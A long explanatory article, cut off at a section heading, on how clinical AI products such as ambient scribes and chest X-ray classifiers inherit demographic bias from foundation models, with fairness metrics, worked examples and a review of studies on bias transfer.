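# How clinical AI products inherit bias from foundation models, and how health organisations can detect it

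## What does it mean for a clinical AI product to inherit bias?

Clinical AI products are programs that hospitals, clinics and insurers use on patients' data, for example to read a chest X-ray, estimate a risk or write up a consultation. Many vendors build on a foundation model instead of training their own model. A foundation model is trained once on very large, broad data and then adapted by others to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and warned that all the models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects. Those defects can include unequal performance between patient groups. A product has an inherited bias if its errors or decisions differ between groups because of the particular foundation model it was built on (its base model), and not because of what the vendor or hospital did afterwards.

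### Who controls each layer of a scribe

In February 2026 Epic, whose electronic records system holds 42% of the hospital market, released an ambient scribe called AI Charting (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*). It records the conversation between clinician and patient, drafts the visit note and queues up orders.

The base models are at the bottom. A scribe needs one model to turn speech into text and another to turn the text into a note. Epic's spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform", but didn't name them. Whoever developed those models controls their weights and training data, and a hospital can inspect neither. The architecture, training data and internal updates of commercial language models often stay private, according to *From Algorithm Performance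 to Laboratory Deployment*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for the vendor, but the vendor may have no contractual way to compel the developer to hand over the documents, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

The next layer is the vendor's adaptation, meaning everything that turns a base model into a product. Epic shares this work with Microsoft on its AI charting tool. Epic told Digital Health News that its phone and tablet apps capture the audio, Microsoft supplies the transcription, the separation of speakers and parts of the note, and Epic assembles the final version (*Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool*, 2025). The vendors control this layer and can replace parts of it. Microsoft also sells a scribe under its own name, Dragon Copilot, and the product's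 *Transparency whitepaper* describes putting new models into production once they have done well in a side-by-side trial against the old ones. The model under a product can therefore change without any action by the hospital.

The records system supplies the templates and fields that the note must fit. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that scribes also inherit this system's conventions, including its billing logic. With AI Charting, the same company supplies both the records system and the scribe, so the hospital can examine only the inputs and outputs.

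Hospital settings are the layer that the deploying organisation (the hospital, clinic or insurer using the product) can both control and inspect. Dragon Copilot's customers, for instance, can set their own templates, prompts and style preferences, and they choose the microphones. The last layer is the clinician, who reads, corrects and signs the draft. The clinician was in the room and can compare each note with what the patient said, but a difference between patient groups shows up over hundreds of visits, so no single clinician is well placed to notice it.

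Alberta Health Services, in Canada, has more control because it built its own scribe, modelled on the open-source platform Berta. Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026) report in *Berta* that 198 emergency physicians at 105 facilities used the scribe for 22,148 sessions between November 2024 and July 2025. Its base models are known: WhisperX for transcription and OpenAI's GPT-4o for the note. The health service keeps the audio and the logs, and it can edit prompts, templates and vocabulary, including the names of Indigenous communities. Vaid and colleagues write that customers of commercial scribes cannot audit how the model behaves. They built the alternative, so they have a stake in the comparison, but Togunwa and Platt also describe vendors limiting access to training data and to performance by demographic group. Alberta Health Services can test GPT-4o but cannot inspect its inner workings.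 Its access has also not yet produced a fairness audit, as the pilot's published results cover usage and cost but not accuracy by patient group.

### Four forms of adaptation

Prompting is the lightest way to adapt a base model. The vendor or hospital writes instructions, the system sends them to the model with the patient's data, and the model's weights don't change. Singapore General Hospital built its scribe, Note Buddy, this way. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians writing templates that fix the note's structure and terminology, sometimes with an example note. It also reports that GPT-4o handles mixed-language transcripts without further training.

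Retrieval adds a search step, in which the system finds documents relevant to the question and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. Dragon Copilot has an extension of this general kind that, according to Microsoft, lets clinicians query external sources enabled for them. The weights again stay fixed, but the answer now also depends on which documents the collection holds and which patients they describe.

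A third form is common in imaging. The base model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers $z$ that represents it, and the vendor trains a small classifier on those numbers alone:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of disease, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the vendor learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the vendor has 1,001 quantities to learn, so a modest set of labelled scans can be enough. The base model stays frozen, so if it has discarded some detail of the image, no choice of $w$ can recover it.

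Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training the model on data from the task, changing its existing weights or adding new ones. Microsoft advertises Dragon Copilot as using fine-tuned generative AI. The term covers both small and large changes, so a "fine-tuned" product can still contain its base model almost unchanged. In *FairLLaVA*, for instance, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained small add-on sets of weights and the connector between image and text, but left the original image encoder and language model unchanged.

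Products can combine these forms, as Dragon Copilot does. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a base model's bias remains in each one.

### Three things that people call bias

The most familiar form of bias is unequal accuracy, where the product makes more errors, or worse ones, for one group of patients. Microsoft lists accented speech that is scarce in the training data among the causes of transcription errors in Dragon Copilot, and names fairness across dialects and accents as a concern. It measures word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, but its whitepaper contains no results by patient group.

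Unequal treatment of identical cases is a separate problem, and a paired-input test checks for it directly. The tester runs the system on two versions of one case that differ only in a demographic detail, such as the patient's recorded race, and compares the outputs. If the detail should make no clinical difference but the outputs still differ systematically over many pairs, the system is treating like cases unequally.

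A product can pass that test and still be less accurate for one group, because changing a word in the record doesn't change the accent on a recording or the quality of a scan. It can also fail the test while being equally accurate for each group. Suppose a triage tool rates the same complaint as more urgent in men than in women. If it rates men too high as often as it rates women too low, its error rate is the same for both, but women wait longer.

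Bias can also mean unequal benefit, where some patients gain more from the product than others, whatever its error rates. In the Singapore study, the share of the consultation clinicians spent looking at the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1% with the scribe. Of the 78 consultations with the scribe, 63 were in English, 14 in Mandarin and one in Malay. Note Buddy also supports Tamil and Cantonese, but the observers saw no consultations in either. The study therefore gives decent evidence of a benefit in those clinics, but almost none on whether Malay or Tamil speakers share in it. Most published evaluations of scribes have looked at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, an October 2026 framework for evaluating AI documentation.

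### Inherited bias and added bias

Any of the three can come from the base model or arise later. Suppose a scribe leaves out more symptoms when the patient has a strong accent. The speech model may have been trained on too few recordings of such accents, in which case the vendor inherited the problem. Or the transcript may be accurate, but the vendor's prompt tells the language model to drop passages that look garbled. Or the clinic that serves most of these patients may have poor microphones. The notes look the same in all three cases, but different people can fix the cause: the model's developer (or a vendor willing to switch models) in the first, the vendor's engineers in the second, and the hospital in the third.

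*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) puts the dependence into a formula:

$$CI = g\big(D_{down},\; f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}),\; A_{down}\big)$$

The inner function $f$ stands for the pretrained model, which results from pretraining data $D_{up}$, a model $M$ and a training method $A_{up}$. The outer function $g$ takes the pretrained model, together with the adaptation data $D_{down}$ and method $A_{down}$, and gives the harm in the finished product. Nobody can compute a number from this, but it shows that bias in the base model is one input among several, so the same base model can do harm in one product and none in another. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) gives the example of a language model that handles African American English badly, which may harm Black users in many applications, but perhaps not in one that describes plants. The warning by Bommasani and colleagues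 that all adapted models inherit the defects is therefore best read as meaning that every adapted model is exposed to them, and that whether patients are harmed depends on how the model is used.

Bias can also emerge from balanced data, through inconsistent labels or because some images are harder to read (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2026, *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*). Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, sorted the sources of bias reported in 87 publications. The composition of the data accounted for 38%, the design of the algorithm for 21% and labelling for 19%. So far, such counts do not show how much bias is inherited, because the same kind of problem can arise at more than one layer. Unrepresentative data, for example, could be the developer's, the vendor's or the hospital's.

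### Measuring a gap

For a product that answers yes or no, four counts summarise its results: true positives (TP, patients with the disease whom it flags), false negatives (FN, patients with the disease whom it misses), true negatives (TN, patients without the disease whom it clears) and false positives (FP, patients without the disease whom it flags).

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

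$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and the underdiagnosis rate is the share it misses. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

Many products give a risk instead of a yes or no, and for these calibration matters. A score $R$ is calibrated in group $g$ if, among the patients of that group who receive the score $r$, a fraction $r$ go on to have the outcome $Y$:

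$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r,\, G=g) = r$$

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in any one of these measures $M$, so $\Delta M = M_A - M_B$. When there are more than two groups, Bhosale and colleagues subtract the worst group's figure from the best group's.

A scribe's output must first be turned into cases that can be counted. One way is to treat each symptom the patient mentioned as a case to detect, and count the share that appear in the note. This takes judgement, because a finding can be phrased in many equally correct ways and an omission can do as much damage as a wrong statement.

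Even a fair product will generally show a gap between groups in some measure. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients each, where the disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 900 |
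| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% |

The error rates are identical, yet a flag is right two times in three in group A and less than half the time in group B, because group B has fewer sick patients and more healthy ones who can be flagged by mistake. Even if the model detected all 100 sick patients in group B, the predictive value there would rise only to 100 out of 190, or 53%. To reach 67% with sensitivity unchanged, false alarms in group B would have to fall from 90 to 40. Specificity would then be about 96% in group B and 90% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

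Risk scores run into a similar conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, sick patients have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients do too. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the disease is equally common in both groups. The core of the argument is short. Let a share $p$ of a group have the disease, and let the average score be $y$ among its sick patients and $x$ among its healthy ones. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to $p$, so

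$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad x = \frac{p\,(1-y)}{1-p}$$

If $y = 0.6$ in both groups of the example, the average for healthy patients, $x$, is 0.10 in group A and about 0.04 in group B. As long as $p$ differs between the groups, $x$ and $y$ can both match only if prediction is perfect, with $y = 1$ and $x = 0$.

Despite this theorem, calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups, though a hospital may need a different cut-off for each. The predictive values would still differ, as in the table. Calibrated scores can also rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups. People often overstate the theorem, as Alluhaibi does in writing that calibration and balanced error rates generally cannot go together when the disease is more common in one group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023)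 calls the broad version of that claim a misconception, because calibration is a property of the scores and error rates depend on the yes-or-no decisions based on them.

A hospital has to decide which gap matters based on what happens to a patient after the output. If software clears X-rays as normal and they drop to the back of the queue, the danger is missed disease, so the gap to watch is in sensitivity. If a flag leads to a biopsy, predictive value matters more, because at the rates in the table, 53% of flagged patients in group B would have a biopsy despite not having the disease, against 33% in group A. If an insurer uses a score to allocate scarce places in a care programme, the score should above all be calibrated in each group, so that 0.3 means the same need in every group. Alluhaibi recommends writing down the chosen measure, the size of gap the organisation will tolerate and the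 cut-off for decisions. It is sensible to do that before anyone has seen the results, because with this many measures a vendor can nearly always find one that looks equal across groups.

Even the right gap can mislead on its own, because a model that misses 40% of the disease in every group has a gap of zero. Bhosale and colleagues warn about this case and use a combined score, the average performance divided by one plus the gap. A model with a sensitivity of 0.60 in both groups then scores 0.60, while a second model with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80 scores 0.85/1.10, or about 0.77. However, the score depends on the units. If the same results are entered as percentages, the ranking reverses, with the second model scoring 85/11, or about 8, and the first scoring 60. A hospital does better to report the gap alongside each group's sensitivity, which shows that both groups are better off with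 the second model.

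## How does bias pass from a base model into the product built on it?

A product built on a base model inherits what that model learned, or failed to learn, in pretraining. Further training can remove some of the resulting biases fairly easily, but others remain or return later.

### Weak features and learned associations

The simplest way for a base model to pass on bias is through features that describe some patients poorly. Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdFair-CLIP* that chest X-ray datasets consist mostly of images of White patients, so models learn less informative features for Black and Asian patients. A classifier trained on the resulting embeddings then has less useful information about these patients.

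Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured this kind of loss on photographs of faces. They took categories with two varieties, such as light hair that is either blond or brown, and pretrained one model on the first variety only and another on the second only. They then fine-tuned both models on 128 images that represented the varieties equally. On the second variety, the model that hadn't met it in pretraining scored 0.124 lower in AUC, on average over 12 such pairs. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

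A model can also learn to associate a group with a disease. In CheXpert Plus, a large X-ray dataset, an enlarged heart is more common among Asian patients than among Black or White patients. Yi and colleagues warn that a model may learn to rely on racial features in the image instead of signs of the disease. Text produces similar associations. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often words for race and gender appear within 100 words of a disease's name in training text. Words for women appeared near HIV/AIDS more often than real case numbers would suggest, and words for Hispanic people appeared less often than expected near almost every disease. But GPT-4 estimated a much higher Hispanic share of tuberculosis cases than the counts would suggest, so a model's associations don't simply copy these frequencies.

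The choice of base model affects bias even when the clinical data stay the same. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021) compared three medical language models that predict diagnoses from patient records. Adding a patient's ethnicity to the record strongly changed PubMedBERT's predictions, making drug abuse more likely for African American patients, for example. The training records contained the same pattern, but the other two models didn't learn it in the same way. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested how readily language models would prescribe opioids. Models trained on an 89-billion-token healthcare corpus overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and underprescribed for the elderly, while models trained on general web text showed different patterns.

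Sometimes a base model is itself built on another model. ClinicalBERT's developers, for example, made it by training BERT, a general language model, further on notes from one hospital. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) changed the patient's race and gender in 98 sentences from those notes and measured how the model's probabilities for certain words changed. Of 32 significant differences from White men, 21 were in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. "Refused", for example, is about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in White patients' (15.4 against 7.8 per 10,000 tokens), yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan's conclusion that the model mostly generates the bias itself goes too far, because the associations could also come from BERT's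 original training, which a comparison with hospital notes can't rule out. And if the notes had no influence, about 16 of the 32 differences would disagree with them by chance. Finding 21 is therefore decent evidence that the notes don't explain the pattern, but weak evidence that the model reverses it.

### Preference training, prompts and retrieved documents

Developers usually train a language model further on judgements of which answers people prefer, which discourages openly biased answers but may leave the underlying associations in place. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the numerical difference between the two versions inside the model grew from layer to layer. The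 researchers could reverse nearly all decisions, though mostly in one direction, by amplifying that difference and adding it back in the middle layers.

Tripathy and Buckmann could also make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. They tested mortgage decisions rather than diagnoses, and no hospital would train a model this way by accident. Even so, a vendor can't assume that a base model which passed a fairness test will still pass it after adaptation. Preference training can also create new bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann cite studies in which tuned models over-correct.

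Prompts and retrieved documents can trigger an association that the base model has learned. A search step typically turns the question into an embedding and fetches the documents whose embeddings are closest. If the question mentions the patient's race, that detail can shift the embedding, and the model may then answer the same clinical question from different evidence. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) varied demographic details in medical questions and found disparities in what the system retrieved and how often it answered correctly. Combining several answers by majority vote improved accuracy and fairness. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) warns that bias can compound across retrieval and answering. Only part of this bias is inherited, because the vendor or hospital chooses the document collection.

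### Errors along a chain

A scribe passes each conversation through two models, and a fact that the first one loses usually can't be recovered by the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speech recogniser keeps 98% of the clinical facts for patients in group A and 95% for those in group B. A summariser then keeps 95% of the remaining facts for both groups. The share that reaches the final note is

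$$\text{A: } 0.98 \times 0.95 = 93.1\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90.3\%$$

In a visit with 40 clinical facts, the note omits about 2.8 facts for a patient in group A and 3.9 for a patient in group B. Almost all of the recogniser's three-point gap between the groups carries over into the note. Because the summariser performs equally well for both groups, auditing it alone would not reveal the gap.

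The relative gap between the groups also looks smaller in the note than in the transcript. The recogniser loses 5% of facts for group B and 2% for group A, a ratio of 2.5. In the note the ratio is only 1.4, because the summariser's own omissions add to both groups' rates. An auditor who compares omission rates in notes would do well to check the transcript too.

This calculation assumes that the summariser keeps the same share of facts from both groups' transcripts. If group B's transcripts contain more garbled phrases and the summariser keeps only 92% of their facts, the note keeps 87.4% overall and the gap grows to 5.7 points. A test on clean transcripts would not detect this. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work from 2018 for the general point that components can each be fair in isolation and still form an unfair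 system.

### How much survives adaptation?

The results of three studies from 2022 and 2023 seem to conflict on how much of a base model's bias remains after further training. None of the studies used clinical data, but their designs are clearer than those of most clinical studies.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a reason to expect persistence. Take a simple classifier with pretrained weights $w$, and train it further on local examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Each training step changes $w$ by a multiple of

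$$(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\,x_i$$

so the weights move only in directions that occur in the local data. Let $v$ be the direction of some feature to which the pretrained model responds. If $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every local example, no amount of training changes $w \cdot v$, and the response stays as strong as before.

They then tested this on image models. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, pretrained a model on the result, and adapted it to other tasks whose images contained no squares. When they added the square to test images, the adapted model misclassified them more often than a model pretrained without the squares did. The effect was weaker when they retrained all the weights than when they retrained only the final layer. Adding squares evenly across the classes of the data used for adaptation removed the bias when they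 retrained all the weights, but only partly when they retrained just the final layer.

A more natural bias also persisted after retraining. The researchers pretrained a model on faces in which most men were old and most women young, then retrained its final layer on equal numbers of young and old people of each sex. The model was still biased towards calling men old.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion for language. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, to identify occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic language in almost 130,000 comments. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the base model, applied a debiasing algorithm to it, or discarded its pretraining altogether. These changes barely affected the disparities after fine-tuning. However strongly they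 debiased the base model, the fine-tuned model identified surgeons correctly 1.3 times as often from biographies with "he" as from biographies with "she".

The fine-tuning data explained far more than the base model's bias did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of correct identifications for women to those for men was 6.5% higher. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the algorithm did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

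Pretraining still mattered. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned particular identity groups, a pretrained model showed almost the same pattern of bias as before (a correlation of 0.93), while the pattern disappeared in a model without pretraining (0.09). The pretrained model rated the single word "gay" as toxic, so it had evidently kept its earlier associations. This fits the argument about directions in the data, that the base model's associations remain where local examples are missing.

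Wang and Russakovsky found that fine-tuning on more local data can reduce the effect of a base model's bias. They pretrained one image model to tell men from women, so that gender dominated its features. They pretrained others on less gendered tasks, such as spotting hats. After they fine-tuned all the weights on 1,024 images, the gendered model produced more bias than the others in 4 of 11 tasks. The choice of base model stopped mattering at about 512 images for detecting earrings, but only at about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Bias transferred more readily when the trait was hard to see or closely tied to gender in the local data.

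Changing the local data also reduced the bias. Women initially made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the fine-tuning images, and the false positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points and left AUC unchanged at 0.88. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 5 points but lowered AUC to 0.85.

| Weights trained | Local data | What happened to the pretrained bias | Study |
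|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | Feature spread evenly across classes | Partly persisted | Salman and colleagues |
| All | Feature absent | Persisted, but more weakly | Salman and colleagues |
| All | Feature spread evenly across classes | Disappeared | Salman and colleagues |
| All | 1,024 images | Showed up in 4 of 11 tasks | Wang and Russakovsky |
| All | About 130,000 comments, minus those mentioning the groups | Persisted | Steed and colleagues |

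These results are mostly consistent. Local training can override a pretrained bias if it can change the relevant weights and the local data contain enough examples that contradict the bias. Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. But they also mention work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer, with the rest frozen, helped models overcome false correlations, although it used as many as 130,216 images. A classifier can learn to ignore an unwanted feature but can't recover detail that the embedding lacks.

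The two studies disagree on whether rebalancing the data reduces bias. It did for Wang and Russakovsky's images, but when Steed and colleagues equalised the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the bias hardly changed. They suggest that equalising the counts doesn't change the sentences around the pronouns. A hospital that adds more women's records to the training data may likewise do little to reduce bias if clinicians describe men and women differently.

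Clinical imaging products often keep the base model frozen, but the way developers adapt it still affects performance gaps between patient groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) attached three different components to one frozen model, Rad-DINO. The simplest was a linear classifier on the model's final embedding, and the most complex drew on several of its layers. AUC for pneumonia rose from 0.791 with the simplest to 0.855 with the most complex, but gaps between patient groups did not change consistently. The most complex component reduced racial gaps for lung lesions and increased them for pneumonia. A gap in one product therefore doesn't show that the base model caused it, although this evidence comes from a single dataset. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably improve fairness either, and it made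 every model but one less fair in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025).

### Prompting and light fine-tuning

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so most of the base model's bias should survive it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* on four language models released in 2023 and 2024, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They took this measurement first from the model's raw next-word probabilities and then with a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

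A correlation that high means that the pattern of bias stayed the same, but the size of the bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a prompt, while the same occupations remained biased in the same direction. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same weights and sentences in both measurements, which makes a close match less surprising. Their results on instructions meant to reduce bias are more useful to a vendor. Methods that told Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers slightly raised its average bias, from 27.8% to between 28.5% and 29.6%. A method that first put neutral placeholders in the question cut it to 5.7%, but changed the pattern much less in two of the other models. A vendor who changes the base model would therefore have to test such a prompt again.

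Light fine-tuning has had mixed effects on bias, which depend heavily on the training data. The most common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *PRIDE* (2025) used it on text selected to reduce bias against LGBTQ+ people, and the bias fell substantially. Soft-prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before the input, had no significant effect. *mFARM* (2025) applied LoRA to ordinary clinical tasks. In emergency triage, one medical model's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.74, and fairness generally changed little. The small change in fairness is a better result than it seems, because before fine-tuning the models often gave every patient the same answer, which treats groups equally in a trivial way. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and a third method on hate speech, and found that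 none was consistently fairer. Queiroz and colleagues call the evidence on such methods in medical imaging inconclusive.

### Does a repair to the base model last?

If adapting a model can preserve its bias, it might also preserve a correction for that bias. Yi and colleagues tested this with chest X-ray models based on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with text. Their version, AdFair-CLIP, trains a second network to predict the patient's race or gender from the main model's embeddings, and trains the main model to make that prediction fail. They compared it with two earlier debiasing methods, FairCLIP and DebiasCLIP.

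The researchers first tested each model without further training, by matching X-rays to written descriptions of diseases. They then froze the image model and trained a linear classifier on 10% of the labelled images in CheXpert Plus. In the last test, called transfer, they used a base model trained on a different X-ray dataset. The table shows how much smaller the racial gaps were than with plain CLIP, averaged over five fairness metrics.

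| Method | No further training | Classifier, same dataset | Classifier, different dataset (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairCLIP | 33.84% | 27.1% | 14.14% |
| DebiasCLIP | 36.85% | 0% | 0% |
| AdFair-CLIP | 54.33% | 44.14% | 31.89% |

FairCLIP's advantage thus fell from 33.84% to 14.14%. Judging by the middle figure, calculated the same way from the study's results, the new classifier appears to account for about a third of the loss and the change of dataset for the rest. Part of the decline also reflects changes in plain CLIP, the baseline. FairCLIP's own racial gap in positive predictions nearly doubled, from 3.2 to 6.0 points, but its gap in error rates hardly changed, from 9.0 to 9.3. The test set had only 450 images, so small differences between methods mean little.

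DebiasCLIP lost its whole advantage because it changes only the scores for matching images with text, which a classifier trained directly on the image embeddings doesn't use. A vendor needs to know which part of a base model the developer debiased and whether the product uses that part.

*FairEnc* (2026), a newer model for detecting glaucoma, debiases both its image and text components. It kept a good balance of accuracy and fairness when researchers trained a linear classifier on its image features. But both tests used the same dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the debiasing would still work at another hospital.

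The evidence on debiasing language models is also mixed. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2021) found that when a model is fine-tuned to reduce bias, some of the benefit can carry over to later tasks, whereas Steed and colleagues found little benefit from debiasing embeddings. Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a word in context, while the algorithm Steed and colleagues used only subtracts an estimated bias from the embeddings.

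## What do studies of medical imaging models show?

Researchers have studied bias in medical foundation models mostly on chest X-rays. Two large public collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, include patients' race, age and sex. Nearly every study of these data finds performance gaps between groups, but it is harder to establish whether the base model causes them.

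### An early comparison

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested a Google model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Google let outsiders obtain embeddings but not change the model, so the researchers trained three classifiers on the embeddings. They compared these with DenseNet-121, an ordinary image network fine-tuned in full on the same CheXpert images. The data covered 42,884 patients, and the researchers resampled the test images to make the groups comparable in age and disease prevalence.

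With the foundation model, performance dropped by 6.8% to 7.8% for women on the label "no finding", and by 10.7% to 11.6% for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). These figures are easy to misread. They are not percentage points of accuracy, and they don't compare the foundation model with the reference model. The measure is Youden's J:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}$$

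Guessing gives a J of 0 and perfect classification gives a J of 1. The researchers set each model's cut-off so that its false positive rate was 20% across all patients, then compared its J for each group with its average J across all groups. For pleural effusion, the simplest classifier had a J of 0.44 in Black patients, 11.6% below its average of about 0.50.

The reference model also performed worse for some groups. The study's preprint, *Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models* (2022), lists J for every group, and the same calculation gives drops of about 3% for women and 5% for Black patients. The foundation model's drops were more than twice as large.

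The two main drops also involve different errors. For the label "no finding", a positive result means that the X-ray looks normal. One of the classifiers recognised 74% of normal X-rays from women and 83% of those from men, but called 20% of abnormal X-rays normal in both groups, so the drop for women came mainly from false alarms. The drop for Black patients came from missed disease. The simplest classifier missed 38% of effusions in Black patients and 27% in White patients, compared with 28% and 22% for the reference model.

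Glocker and colleagues concluded that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use. The warning is reasonable, but their comparison can't show that pretraining caused the larger gaps. They trained all of the reference model's weights on CheXpert, but kept the foundation model frozen after pretraining mostly on Indian X-rays. The foundation model also performed worse than the reference model in every group. The researchers suggest that freezing may explain part of the difference.

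### Encoding versus use

Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, although it is hard to locate the signal in the image. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists 480 chest X-rays, and the radiologists' guesses about race were only marginally better than chance. A simple classifier on the embeddings of the CheXzero model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

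Many researchers took this as an explanation for unequal diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues, for instance, studied the directions in which the Google model's embeddings varied most, which also separated sick from healthy patients. These directions differed between sexes or races in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 4 of 12 for the reference model. But a classifier for pneumonia can ignore information about race even if the embedding contains it. Researchers test whether the classifier uses this information by removing it and seeing what changes.

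Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did so on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they first measured encoding, meaning how well a simple classifier could read the characteristic from the embedding. They then predicted the embeddings $X$ from the characteristic $a$, subtracted the prediction $\hat{X}(a)$, and retrained the disease classifier on what remained. The loss of accuracy measures use:

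$$\text{use} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}\big(X - \hat{X}(a)\big)$$

| Characteristic | Encoding (AUC) | Use (fall in AUC for diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers used heart failure more than ten times as much as they used race, although the embeddings encoded race more clearly. How much they used a characteristic depended most on how strongly it was associated with the finding in the patients' records, which explained about half of the variation. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUC by 0.026 but didn't narrow the AUC gaps between sexes or age groups.

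In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) got a different result on CheXpert. They erased sex, race and age from the embeddings of BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and text. Before erasure, the underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure cut that gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients also shrank with BiomedCLIP, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but that change could be due to chance.

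The two studies can both be right, because they measured different gaps. Suppose the embedding of every patient in one group contains an extra component $u$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then adds the same amount, $w \cdot u$, to the score of each patient in that group, sick or healthy. The order of patients within the group doesn't change, so neither does the group's AUC. But more or fewer patients pass a fixed cut-off, which changes both the share of sick patients missed and the share of healthy patients flagged. Erasing $u$ would close a gap in error rates that arises this way, without changing either group's AUC.

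Neither study removed all demographic information. A more complex classifier could still predict sex from Kim and colleagues' edited embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. Their result therefore applies to simple classifiers like the ones they trained, and is weaker evidence about a product that puts a larger network on top of the embeddings.

### Ranking and cut-offs

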